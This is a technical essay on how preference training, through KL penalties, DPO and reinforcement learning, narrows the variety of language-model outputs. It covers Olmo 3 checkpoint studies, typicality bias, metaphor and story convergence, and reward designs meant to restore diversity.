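Win rate doesn't reward a model for varying its texts, but developers also penalize the model during training for moving away from its original behavior. The size of that penalty largely determines how much variety survives. In simple cases, we can calculate the result exactly.

### From votes to probabilities

Suppose a prompt has two acceptable answers, text 1 and text 2, and 60% of judges prefer text 1. Developers fit the Bradley–Terry model by looking for the scores that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. With only two texts, the best fit reproduces the vote exactly, which requires a score gap of

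*r*₁ − *r*₂ = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41.

An 80/20 vote gives a gap of 1.39. No information about the vote split has been lost so far, because a gap of 0.41 can be converted back into 60/40.

A model loses range when developers train it to earn high scores. If that is the only aim, the best-scoring model always writes the top-scoring text, even when just 51% of judges prefer it, as in an example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024).

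In practice developers subtract a *KL penalty* (short for Kullback–Leibler), mainly because reward models are imperfect and a policy that only chases the score can exploit their mistakes. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it was just before preference training. The policy then maximizes

average of *r(y)* − β × average of ln[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)],

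where both averages run over the texts the policy writes, and β sets the price of moving away.

At the best policy, shifting a sliver of probability from one text to another can't improve the total. The gain from a little extra probability must therefore be the same for every text. That gain is *r(y)* − β ln[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)] − β, and setting it equal to a constant gives

π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r(y)*/β).

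The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities must be scaled to add up to one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

For two texts, the formula gives the trained model's odds as the reference model's odds multiplied by the odds in the vote raised to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the trained model writes text 1 if the reference model writes both texts equally often.

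| Judges who prefer text 1 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

With β at 1, the policy reproduces the 60/40 vote. With β at 0.1, the odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the effective number of texts drops from 1.96 to 1.09. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues.

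Slocum and colleagues prove that the trained model's probability for a text is proportional to π_ref(*y*) · *p*^(1/β), where *p* is the share of people who prefer it. With more than two texts, *p* is the share who like that text best, provided people's preferences fit the Bradley–Terry pattern. In one of their examples, 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people favour four different answers to a question about the best way to reduce income inequality. If the reference model gives all four equally often and β is 0.1, the trained model gives the first answer more than 99.99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Santurkar and others in which real models were often almost this lopsided, putting over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

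The same arithmetic applies to weak preferences. Slocum and colleagues argue that even if people barely care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, the optimal policy will use one of them nearly always. This is true only if people lean slightly one way and β is very low. In the table, a 51% preference gives a 98/2 split at a β of 0.01 but only 60/40 at 0.1, and an exact tie leaves the reference model's split unchanged.

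### When concentration helps

Some of the lost variety wasn't worth keeping. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for some of their training, and much of that disagreement is probably random error. If 60% of raters pick the better answer and 40% make a mistake, a model that reproduced the vote would give the worse answer 40% of the time. Raising the odds to a high power then works like a majority vote, which cancels out individual mistakes. But the reward model is trained on the same 60/40 split whether the 40% made a mistake or have different tastes.

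Concentration can also help or hurt problem solving. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. If β is 0.1 and the reference model uses both methods equally often, the trained model would use coordinates about once in 59 attempts. In their tests on real maths problems, ordinary DPO did best on the easy and medium ones, where the favoured method usually works. On the hardest ones, more varied models did better when allowed many attempts.

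A low β also removes bad texts. Suppose a reference model writes nine clumsy stories for every good one, and 90% of judges prefer the good one. With β at 1, half of the trained model's stories are still clumsy, but with β at 0.1, fewer than one in 300 million are. The same setting turns a 60/40 preference between two equally likely good stories into a 98/2 split in the model's output. Developers who lower β to get rid of bad writing therefore also lose much of the variety in good writing.

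### A head start that training preserves

When judges like two texts equally, the exponential factors cancel, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them. If the reference model wrote the first text 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, the optimal policy does too, whatever the value of β.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when a computer checks the answers during training, a correct answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so all correct solutions tie. Training makes correct solutions more common overall, but an unusual correct method stays as rare relative to the usual one as it was before.

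A rarer text can overtake a more common one even if judges only slightly prefer it. Starting from 90/10 with β at 0.1, text 2 becomes as common as text 1 once 55.5% of judges prefer it. If 60% prefer it, it makes up about 87% of the output. The two texts stay reasonably balanced only within a narrow range of votes, and that range shrinks as β falls. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with a common answer that scored 0.75 and a rarer one that scored 1. The formula predicted that the rarer answer would overtake when β fell below 0.132, and in the simulation it overtook between 0.15 and 0.10.

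A high β has the opposite problem, because the reference model's probabilities can outweigh the judges' preferences. If 60% of judges prefer one of two texts, but the reference model writes it only 10% of the time, a policy trained with β at 1 still writes it only 14% of the time. Xiao and colleagues emphasize that this happens even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. Setting β to 1 therefore matches the judges' split only if the reference model was equally likely to write either text.

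### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Training reduces a model's variety when it maximizes the average score with a KL penalty too weak to balance that goal. With no penalty, a 51/49 vote between two texts leaves the model producing only the winner. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both trace the loss of variety to the KL penalty, but that wording is confusing because a larger penalty keeps more of the reference model's variety.

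Slocum and colleagues' more specific criticism is more convincing. The KL penalty both spreads probability over many texts and keeps the policy close to the reference model, and β controls both effects. A developer who raises β to get more variety therefore also brings back the reference model's clumsy stories and the choices it already favoured.

*Mode collapse* means that a policy puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer when many would do. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" fairly describes training with the low KL penalty weights (β) that developers normally use, but not training with every KL penalty. In simulations by GX-Chen and colleagues, policies trained with a larger β covered several high-scoring kinds of answer, though they also gave more low-scoring ones.

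Changing the type of penalty doesn't solve this by itself. The usual KL penalty averages over texts that the policy writes. Some researchers have used a version that averages over texts the reference model writes, hoping to stop the policy from dropping any of them. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with a low β, a policy trained this way still concentrates on the highest-scoring answers and keeps equally good answers at their old ratio. Xiao and colleagues find that a much broader family of penalties also fails to remove the reference model's influence.

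The formula never gives a text zero probability if the reference model could write it, however strong the concentration. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on this in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where they train one model to write faulty reasoning steps and another to catch them. As long as β is above zero, the first model can't literally end up with only one kind of error. Calling this concentration of probability "collapse" is therefore an exaggeration.

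For users, it may not matter much whether training removes an answer or only makes it very rare. Someone who asks the same question ten times will almost certainly not see an answer that comes up once in a million tries. Sampling settings can also remove answers that are still possible after training. Suppose two texts first differ at a single word, and the model gives the first text's word a probability of 98%. A top-p of 0.9 keeps only that word, so the second text never appears.

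### How training can break a tie

The formula describes the best possible policy, but a real training run may stop well before it gets there. Sinha and colleagues study what happens along the way. In their simplified model, a policy chooses among a few outcomes, and training raises its average reward in tiny steps, with no penalty. The *advantage* *a* of an outcome is its reward minus the policy's current average. If *p* is the policy's probability for an outcome, then for any two outcomes *i* and *j*,

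rate of change of ln(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ.

The policy learns only from outcomes it samples, so an outcome's advantage counts in proportion to how often the policy already chooses it. Suppose stories A and B both earn a reward of 1, story C earns 0, and the policy starts by writing them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying that advantage by each story's probability gives 0.10 for A but only 0.06 for B, so training favors A even though both earn the same reward. By the time C has dropped to 1%, A is at 78% and B is at 21%.

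Sinha and colleagues call this kind of collapse inevitable, even when rewards are equal, but their equation supports a slightly narrower claim. If all the outcomes earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the policy wouldn't change. A gains on B only while the policy still produces something worse, and the gap grows more slowly as C becomes rarer. Language models nearly always produce some worse answers, so this condition isn't very restrictive.

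They also tested the idea on a small grid, where a policy moves step by step to one of two end points that earn the same reward. There were 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second. They trained the policy with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against others from the same batch, and added a bonus for randomness. The policy found both end points early on, but by the end of training it went to the first nearly every time. Something similar could happen with stories if a model knows many ways to write one premise and only a few ways to write another.

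A KL penalty counteracts this drift. At the optimum, A and B would return to their original ratio of five to three. Sinha and colleagues reply that the penalty only opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning. The two analyses are compatible if the formula describes where training would end and the equation describes how the model gets there. If training stops early, the model may be less varied than the formula predicts for texts that tie, and more varied for texts that don't.

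### Judges who prefer the familiar

If judges tend to prefer the kind of text the reference model already writes most, their taste reinforces the model's habits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that judges do, and call this tendency *typicality bias*. They base the idea on well-known findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, and tend to find text that is easy to process more truthful and better written.

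To test it, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each response was by the average log-probability per token that a base model gave it. The more typical response tended to be rated more helpful. When it was more typical by one standard deviation, it got the higher rating about 59% of the time. The result was almost the same for both base models they used, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

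Training can amplify the judges' 59% preference for more typical writing, as it can any other preference. Suppose a reference model writes two kinds of story equally often, and the two are equally good, but the first kind is one standard deviation more typical. Judges then favor the first kind by odds of 1.42 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 33 to 1, so the trained model writes the more typical kind 97% of the time.

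*Verbalized Sampling* gives a formula for the effect. If a text's score includes α times its log-probability under the reference model, then among equally good texts the policy's probabilities are proportional to the reference model's raised to the power 1 + α/β. The fitted values of α, 0.57 and 0.65, can't be put directly into this formula, because the paper estimated them from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole text. For texts of 100 tokens, the matching α would be 100 times smaller. With a fitted α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, this correction lowers the power from 6.7, which would turn a 90/10 split into odds of more than two million to one, to about 1.06. The 59% figure is a safer guide to the size of the bias.

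The 59% also may not all be bias. Two equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a clear response is probably easier for a base model to predict. Some of the judges' apparent preference for familiar text could therefore be a preference for better writing. HelpSteer also covers general requests to an assistant, so the result may not carry over to fiction, where readers might be more open to unusual writing.

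In a second test, on four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. This test is weaker because the responses weren't matched on correctness, and better responses may be more predictable. In one dataset, GPT-4 rather than a person judged the responses.

If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that any reward model that matched the judges perfectly would also match their preference for conventional text. The paper finds no such built-in tendency in fine-tuning on example texts, which can leave a model more varied or less varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data.

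Typicality bias might also help explain why models from rival companies resemble each other. Their base models learn from much of the same text, so what is typical for one is probably typical for the others. If every company's judges favour typical responses, the companies will push their models in the same direction even without copying one another.

### Close calls

When judges are evenly split, a small error in the reward model's scores can make the model produce one text far more often than the other. With β at 0.1, an error of 0.2 in one text's favour turns a 50/50 split into 88/12, and an error of 0.5 raises that text's share to more than 99%. The same reward model scores every answer during training, so the error favours the same text each time and doesn't average out.

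Most preference datasets can't show how well reward models handle such cases, because they have too few judges per item. With three judges, a pair of texts that splits the public evenly will get a unanimous verdict a quarter of the time. Jiang and colleagues therefore had 25 people judge each item in a new dataset based on 50 of their open-ended prompts. For each prompt, the judges rated 15 responses from 1 to 5 and compared 10 pairs of responses, which produced 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. The judges often disagreed about which response was better, and for some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options.

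Jiang and colleagues then scored the same responses with six leading reward models, four language models acting as judges, and 56 language models that scored each response by how predictable it was to them. In all three groups, scores matched the average human rating less closely when responses were similar in quality or when annotators disagreed about them. The researchers conclude that reward models give different scores to responses that people like about equally, which leads models trained on those scores to overvalue one response.

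That may be true, but lower correlations are only indirect evidence for it. The readings of a thermometer accurate to within a degree will correlate well with the temperature over a year and badly over an hour, though the thermometer is equally accurate in both cases. Correlations similarly fall when responses have nearly equal ratings, because any error is then large compared with the real differences. Disagreement among annotators could have a similar effect, since the average of 25 scattered ratings is less precise and rarely very high or very low.

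A more direct test would take responses that people rate equally, measure how much a reward model's scores for them differ, and compare those differences with β. If the differences are often several times larger than β, a trained model will mostly write whichever response its reward model happened to score highest.

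## At which stage of training does variety disappear?

The theory predicts how far preference training will narrow a model, given the reference model it starts from. But developers have usually already fine-tuned that reference model on example answers, which may have removed a good deal of variety. To separate the effects of the two stages, researchers need *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training, and most companies keep theirs private.

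This secrecy led to an early mistake. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, described OpenAI's text-davinci-002 as far more confident in its answers than its base model. The essay's original title attributed this to RLHF, but OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on highly rated samples, and it showed more collapse than models that did go through RLHF. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* adds that the method used the same human feedback data. People's judgments therefore still shaped the model, through the choice of examples it learned from.

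Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made one of the first careful comparisons between stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 inputs from versions of LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, before and after RLHF. In both summarizing and following instructions, RLHF made the answers to a given input much less varied, though it also helped the models handle unfamiliar inputs. But the "before" model had already been fine-tuned, so the comparison can't show how much variety fine-tuning had removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* covers each step and reports that fine-tuning and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

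### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues had many more checkpoints to compare, because Olmo 3's developers publish them from every stage of training. The team tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including maths, code, summaries, contested opinions and stories. They generated 16 outputs per prompt and measured variety mainly by the average embedding distance between them.

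Three lines of models start from the same base model. For the Think line, the developers fine-tuned the base model on about 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then ran DPO on preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The Instruct line went through the same three steps, but its fine-tuning examples had no written-out reasoning and came from more sources, including several GPT models. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

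Averaged over all tasks, fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. Preference training removed another 4 percentage points in the Think line and 23 in the Instruct line. Reinforcement learning then restored 4 points in the Think line and removed another 5 in the Instruct line, leaving 38% of the original variety in the Think line and 34% in the Instruct line.

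The 38% loss in the Instruct line is the net result of two rounds of fine-tuning. The developers started that line from the Think model, which was already fine-tuned, rather than from the base model. The broader examples in the second round restored a median of 40% of the variety that the first had removed, so later training can reverse part of the loss.

Fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in stories in both model lines. The table shows the share of the base model's variety that each stage removed, the effective number of kinds of story (the Vendi score), and how often OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, preferred each checkpoint's stories to the base model's.

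| Checkpoint | Variety removed at this stage | Effective number | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 6.9 | – |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 56% | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after preference training | 6% | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 1% | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after fine-tuning | 49% | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after preference training | 9% | 2.8 | 96.9% |
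| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 4% | 2.6 | 97.3% |

The fine-tuned models already won at least 93% of comparisons while producing about three kinds of story, before any training on preference pairs. Pairwise comparisons didn't detect the loss of variety, which follows from the arithmetic, but in this case they didn't cause most of it.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and their stories won about half of their comparisons with the base model's. Both results would be expected if training had hardly changed how they write stories, and their rewards had little to do with fiction. Even on school-level maths problems, they got only 50% to 61% right at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Their training had no KL penalty, so the theory predicts that it should have concentrated their output. But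 because the training seems to have had so little effect on their stories, the retained variety is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning would do if readers' preferences supplied the reward.

Text length may account for part of the drop in the other two lines. Karouzos and colleagues report that length doesn't explain their results, but they compare average lengths between tasks, not between stages of training. Reasoning before answering explains less of the drop. When they suppressed the finished Think model's reasoning, its stories regained only about 13% of the lost variety.

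### Lost mistakes or lost ideas

A model's outputs can become less varied because it makes fewer mistakes, which is not a problem. To distinguish this from a harmful loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all 16 outputs and among only the correct ones. If variety falls just as much among the correct outputs, the model has lost good answers, but if it falls only in the full set, the model has mostly lost errors.

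On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the average distance between all outputs fell from 0.411 for the base model to 0.093 for the finished Instruct model, a drop of 0.318. Among correct programs, it fell from 0.123 to 0.091, a drop of 0.032. About a tenth of the lost variety was therefore real narrowing. The share was well over half for maths problems and more than four fifths for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set format.

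The programming figure may hide some of the narrowing because the base model solved so few problems. Given 16 attempts at each problem, it solved only 14% of them at least once, while the Instruct model solved 98%. The problems the base model solved were probably easy ones with little room for different solutions.

Karouzos and colleagues restricted this analysis to six tasks on which a program could mark each output right or wrong. No such test exists for stories, so it's unclear how much of their lost variety was among bad ones. Karouzos and colleagues also cite Shypula and others, who found that preference-trained models keep more variety than one might expect when only high-quality outputs are counted. A model that seldom writes good stories can't produce many different good ones. To find out how much variety Olmo 3 lost among its good stories, researchers could ask people which stories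 from each checkpoint are worth reading, then measure the variety of only those.

### Compared with human authors

Whether preference training looks like a minor cause also depends on which texts are compared. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li and colleagues compared the stories' original endings with continuations by four checkpoints of the larger Olmo 32B, five per opening. Their main results concern stories from The New Yorker.

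Li and colleagues measured theme by the distances between the embeddings of consecutive sentences. Authors tend to stay on one subject for a while and then jump, so these distances are uneven. The standard deviation of the distances divided by their mean was 0.105 for the authors, 0.096 for the base model, 0.089 after fine-tuning and 0.081 after preference training. Fine-tuning and preference training contributed about equally to the decline, and reinforcement learning added nothing to it.

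For style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content. The base model's continuations varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did. Fine-tuning cut this to 0.84 times the human level, and preference training cut it to 0.49. Fine-tuning therefore removed 86% of the base model's variation, and preference training only another 6 percentage points. But most of what fine-tuning removed was variation beyond the human level, while preference training took the model from slightly less varied than the human authors to about half as varied.

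One might expect a single model to vary less than the many people who wrote the originals, but that would not explain why the five continuations of the same opening also became more alike. Their variation in style fell to 83% of the base model's after fine-tuning and to about 40% after preference training. Preference training therefore caused most of the loss, the reverse of what Karouzos and colleagues found for whole stories. Both results may be right, because an opening fixes much of the plot and leaves mainly style to vary. The drop after fine-tuning is also harder to interpret than the later one, because the prompt format changed at the same time. Li and colleagues gave the base model plain text and the other checkpoints a chat-style request.

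Emotion changed differently. A classifier labelled about 20% of the authors' sentences as showing conflict, compared with 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the finished model's. It labelled 29% of the authors' sentences as neutral, compared with 13% of the base model's and 45% of the finished model's.

Someone could reply that a good editor would also calm down an overwrought draft. Li and colleagues object that the finished model ended up further from the authors than the base model had been, but their figures don't support this. The base model had 27 points too much conflict and the finished model about 12 points too little, while the two were equally far off on neutral sentences. Their stronger objection is that the New Yorker's stories had professional editors, yet each stage up to preference training moved the model's style further from that of the stories. Li and colleagues didn't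 survey readers, so it is still unknown whether readers would find the continuations flat.

### Did the base model already have its favourites?

If fine-tuning accounts for most of the loss, the examples could have taught the model its clichés or brought out ones it already had. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the model already had them. They started with checkpoints of Olmo 3 and of Tülu 3, another open family, and found that answers to Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended prompts were already very alike after fine-tuning. Later stages made the answers only slightly more alike, and mostly the same prompts continued to produce the most uniform answers.

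They then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 ordinary instructions and 30 metaphors of the form "[topic] is a [vehicle]", where the *vehicle* is what the topic is compared to. None of the metaphors was about time, nostalgia, doubt, language or hope, and none used the vehicles they were looking for. When the model wrote 100 metaphors on each of those five topics, it still had a clear favourite vehicle for every topic except hope, and it can't have learned these favourites from the 30 metaphors.

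Next, they added one metaphor per topic to the training set and checked whether the model would adopt it.

- When the added vehicle was already the model's favourite, it appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors.
- When it had been only the sixth most common, it appeared in 1% to 12%.
- When it was a food, which the model had never chosen, it didn't catch on. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still most often compared time to a river.

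In Fortier and colleagues' follow-up, the food metaphor for time took hold once the training set contained five to seven copies. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it is therefore too strong. Real fine-tuning sets have millions of examples, and a phrase that the models writing those examples overuse could easily appear more than seven times, though it would also compete with far more text. The experiment does establish that a model picks up a metaphor much more readily if it already tends toward it.

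They also tested base models, which have had no fine-tuning. Given the text "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", Llama's base model compared time to a wide range of things, from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before that text, it compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. The base models of Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. The effect was weaker for metaphors about hope, where no single comparison exceeded 34%.

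So base models do contain the clichés, but they produce them much less often until something makes them write like an assistant. Suppose a base model treats a request for a metaphor as equally likely to come from a poem, a sermon, a joke or a chatbot transcript, and has one fixed metaphor for each. It will produce four different metaphors. If fine-tuning then teaches it that every request comes from a chatbot transcript, it will produce only the chatbot one, which it had already learned in pretraining. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right, because fine-tuning can reduce variety without teaching the model any new clichés.

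The chatbot favourites may also have come from earlier chatbots. Web pages now contain a lot of AI-written text, so a recent base model can learn how assistants write before its developers fine-tune it. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge. They didn't examine any pretraining data, so they can't say where the favourites came from.

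In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using bare requests such as "Write a story", and found at least one of 11 words in 88.3% of them. More than half the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character called Elias. That name occurred 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 2.7 times in recent published novels and about 4 times in the fiction among Olmo 3's pretraining data. A word's frequency in pretraining data alone therefore doesn't explain why models favour it.

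Post-training data doesn't offer an easy explanation either. Only 3.8% of the stories in Olmo 3's post-training data contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% in the fine-tuning data to 8.0% in the preferred answers used for preference training and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Models probably wrote many of those answers, so the words could be a symptom of earlier narrowing rather than a sign that the later stages cause it. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, and so towards the safest ones. Counting how many stories from each Olmo 3 checkpoint mention lighthouses or Elias, including stories from the base model with an assistant-style prompt, would show when these become common.

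### How much could a better reward fix?

For Olmo 3's stories, preference training accounts for about 10% of the total loss of variety in the Think line and 15% in the Instruct line. Across all 15 tasks, the figures are about 6% and 35%. These shares probably understate the influence of preferences. Some of the models that wrote the fine-tuning examples, including GPT-4, had gone through preference training themselves, so their answers would pass on some of its effects. Developers can also use ratings to choose fine-tuning examples, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002. In the comparison with human authors, preference training accounted for most of the shortfall in style.

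The stages also appear to interact. The Instruct line had more variety left after fine-tuning than the other line but lost more in preference training, and the two ended with almost the same amount. Because this comparison covers only two lines, whose preference data also differed, it only suggests that a developer who broadened the fine-tuning examples but left preference training unchanged would lose much of the benefit.

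Changing only the reward has the opposite weakness, because fine-tuning has already narrowed the model by then. If the later stages had removed no variety, Olmo 3's stories would have had an effective number of about 3 instead of 2.6, still far below the base model's 6.9, though not all of that lost variety was worth having. The KL penalty would make variety harder to recover, because it holds the policy close to the fine-tuned model. A reward that merely stops favouring sameness would therefore recover little. It would have to favour difference strongly enough to bring back kinds of story that fine-tuning had made rare, and the model may now write some of those too rarely for the reward to reinforce them.

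## How can a reward count the differences between outputs?

A fine-tuned model can often still write the answers it rarely gives, so the easiest way to get more variety is to ask for it. Jiang and colleagues doubted that anything short of new training would be enough, because their models' answers stayed alike under min-p, a sampling method designed to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this a poor test, because a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's inventors found no advantage over ordinary sampling. Min-p's failure is therefore weak evidence against other remedies.

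They instead tested five new wordings of the prompt, with the same 15 models and 12 topics as in their study of metaphors. The mildest only added the word "creative". Another cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, and a third told it to work out which metaphor most language models would give, then choose a different one.

All five wordings spread the answers' embeddings further apart. With the poet prompt, the pooled answers varied along about 120 effective dimensions, compared with 44 for the plain request. Longer answers can't explain the increase, because the wording with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

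The ideas changed less than the embeddings. Among answers that a labelling model could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the two strongest wordings. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. The labelling model also failed to classify 39% to 45% of the answers under those wordings, compared with 20% before, so some of the new metaphors may have been too muddled to express one clear idea. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the metaphors were any good.

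Zhang and colleagues, who measured typicality bias, propose a different kind of prompt in *Verbalized Sampling*. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. They reason that a request for one joke typically gets the most typical joke, while the most typical response to a request for a distribution is a varied list. They report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did, and that more capable models benefited more. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would give each answer.

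A varied list in one response helps the person who reads it more than it helps the public. Dhingra notes that current models tend to offer variety within a single response but lose variety across separate responses. If a thousand people get the same five jokes and each picks one, the group ends up with at most five different jokes.

### Spreading probability over good texts

Prompts only help when someone uses them, so a developer who wants variety by default has to change the training objective. The developer can still score one text at a time.

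Slocum and colleagues start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two quantities. One is the *cross-entropy*, the average of −ln π_ref(*y*), which is high when the policy writes texts that the reference model would rarely write. The other is the policy's own entropy, the average of −ln π(*y*), which is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The penalty is the first minus the second, and both carry the weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy a separate weight, α. The best policy is then

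π(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^(β/α) · exp(*r(y)*/α).

Setting α equal to β gives the usual formula. A larger α makes the policy less sensitive to small differences in reward, without keeping it closer to the reference model.

The table applies this to two earlier examples, with β set to 0.1. In the first, two good stories are equally common and the vote between them splits 60/40. In the second, ten stories are equally common, nine of them are clumsy, and 90% of judges prefer the good one.

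| Entropy weight α | Split between two good stories | Share of clumsy stories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual penalty) | 98/2 | under 1 in 300 million |
| 0.2 | 88/12 | about 1 in 6,600 |
| 1 | 60/40 | half |

A moderate α restores some variety with little loss of quality, but an α high enough to reproduce the judges' split also brings back the clumsy writing. Slocum and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. After ordinary DPO, it often reused the same doctor's name and the same relationship. Doubling α relative to β varied both and damaged the text much less than raising the token temperature, which produced strings of non-words. The method gave a better trade-off than temperature on all nine pairings of a quality measure with a diversity measure, though quality still fell as α rose.

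GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. The developer sets a threshold that a text must reach to count as good. Among the good texts in a batch, the one that the reference model is most likely to write becomes the anchor, *z*. Every good text *y* then earns

*r(z)* + β ln[π_ref(*z*)/π_ref(*y*)].

When this reward is put into the usual formula for the best policy, π_ref(*y*) cancels out, and every good text gets the same probability. The change in reward is often tiny. If β is 0.1 and the reference model writes one good text 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the rarer one gets an extra reward of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22.

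One test of this reward used a task with two right answers, the numbers 1 and 2. Under ordinary training, all but one run settled on a single number. With the new reward, many runs gave both about equally often. The results on open-ended chat prompts are less clear. The better of two versions gave 4.62 distinct answers per prompt, compared with 3.96 after GRPO, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.25, and the average embedding distance was identical. A reward model not used in training scored the new model's answers higher.

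Both methods have the weakness of counting texts rather than ideas. A model that tells the lighthouse story in a thousand equally likely wordings has an entropy of ln 1,000, or about 6.9. A model that tells ten equally likely stories, each in one wording, has an entropy of only ln 10, or about 2.3. Giving every good text equal probability has a similar effect, because a premise that can be worded in more ways gets a larger share of the probability.

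Sinha and colleagues come closer to counting ideas. They reward outcomes, such as a chemical structure or a logical hypothesis, that many different texts can express. They divide each outcome's reward by its probability, so common outcomes lose the advantage they get in ordinary training from being sampled more often. In the simplified model, training settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so two outcomes with rewards of 7 and 6 end up with probabilities of 54% and 46%.

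On puzzles with a known list of valid hypotheses, training with this method instead of GRPO raised the share of valid hypotheses the model found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for three-dimensional shapes, and from 10% to 61% for logical programs. The method suits puzzles because invalid answers can get a reward of zero. In other tasks, even a small reward for poor answers can add up. If one good kind of story got a reward of 7 and ten poor kinds got 1 each, a model that wrote each kind in proportion to its reward would write poor stories 59% of the time.

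Nobody can look up an outcome's probability, so the method estimates it from the outcome's share of the sampled group. With groups of four, the estimate was so coarse that the method hardly beat GRPO on causal graphs. Because of this estimate, a text's score also depends on the other texts in its group.

### Paying for difference

That dependence is what a *set-level reward* uses deliberately. Suppose a model writes lighthouse stories with probability *p* and ghost stories the rest of the time. The chance that two of its stories have different premises is

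2*p*(1 − *p*).

This is zero for a model that writes only lighthouse stories or only ghost stories, and it reaches its maximum of one half when *p* is one half. No average of single-text scores can behave like this, because a mixture of two policies can never have a higher average than the better of the two.

With more than two premises, the chance of a difference is 1 − Σ *p*². A developer who adds λ times this chance to the average quality gets

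average quality + λ(1 − Σ *p*²).

When λ is 3, this matches the score given by the imaginary reader whose memory kept up with the model, apart from a constant. Here, software keeps track of what that reader had to remember.

To train on this, a developer has to divide the credit among the individual texts. Suppose a model writes four stories rated 7, 7, 7 and 6, and the first three share a premise. Each story scores its quality plus λ times the share of the other three that differ from it. Only one of the other three differs from each lighthouse story, so those score 7 + λ/3. The odd story differs from all three and scores 6 + λ. It comes out ahead when

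6 + λ > 7 + λ/3, which means λ > 1.5.

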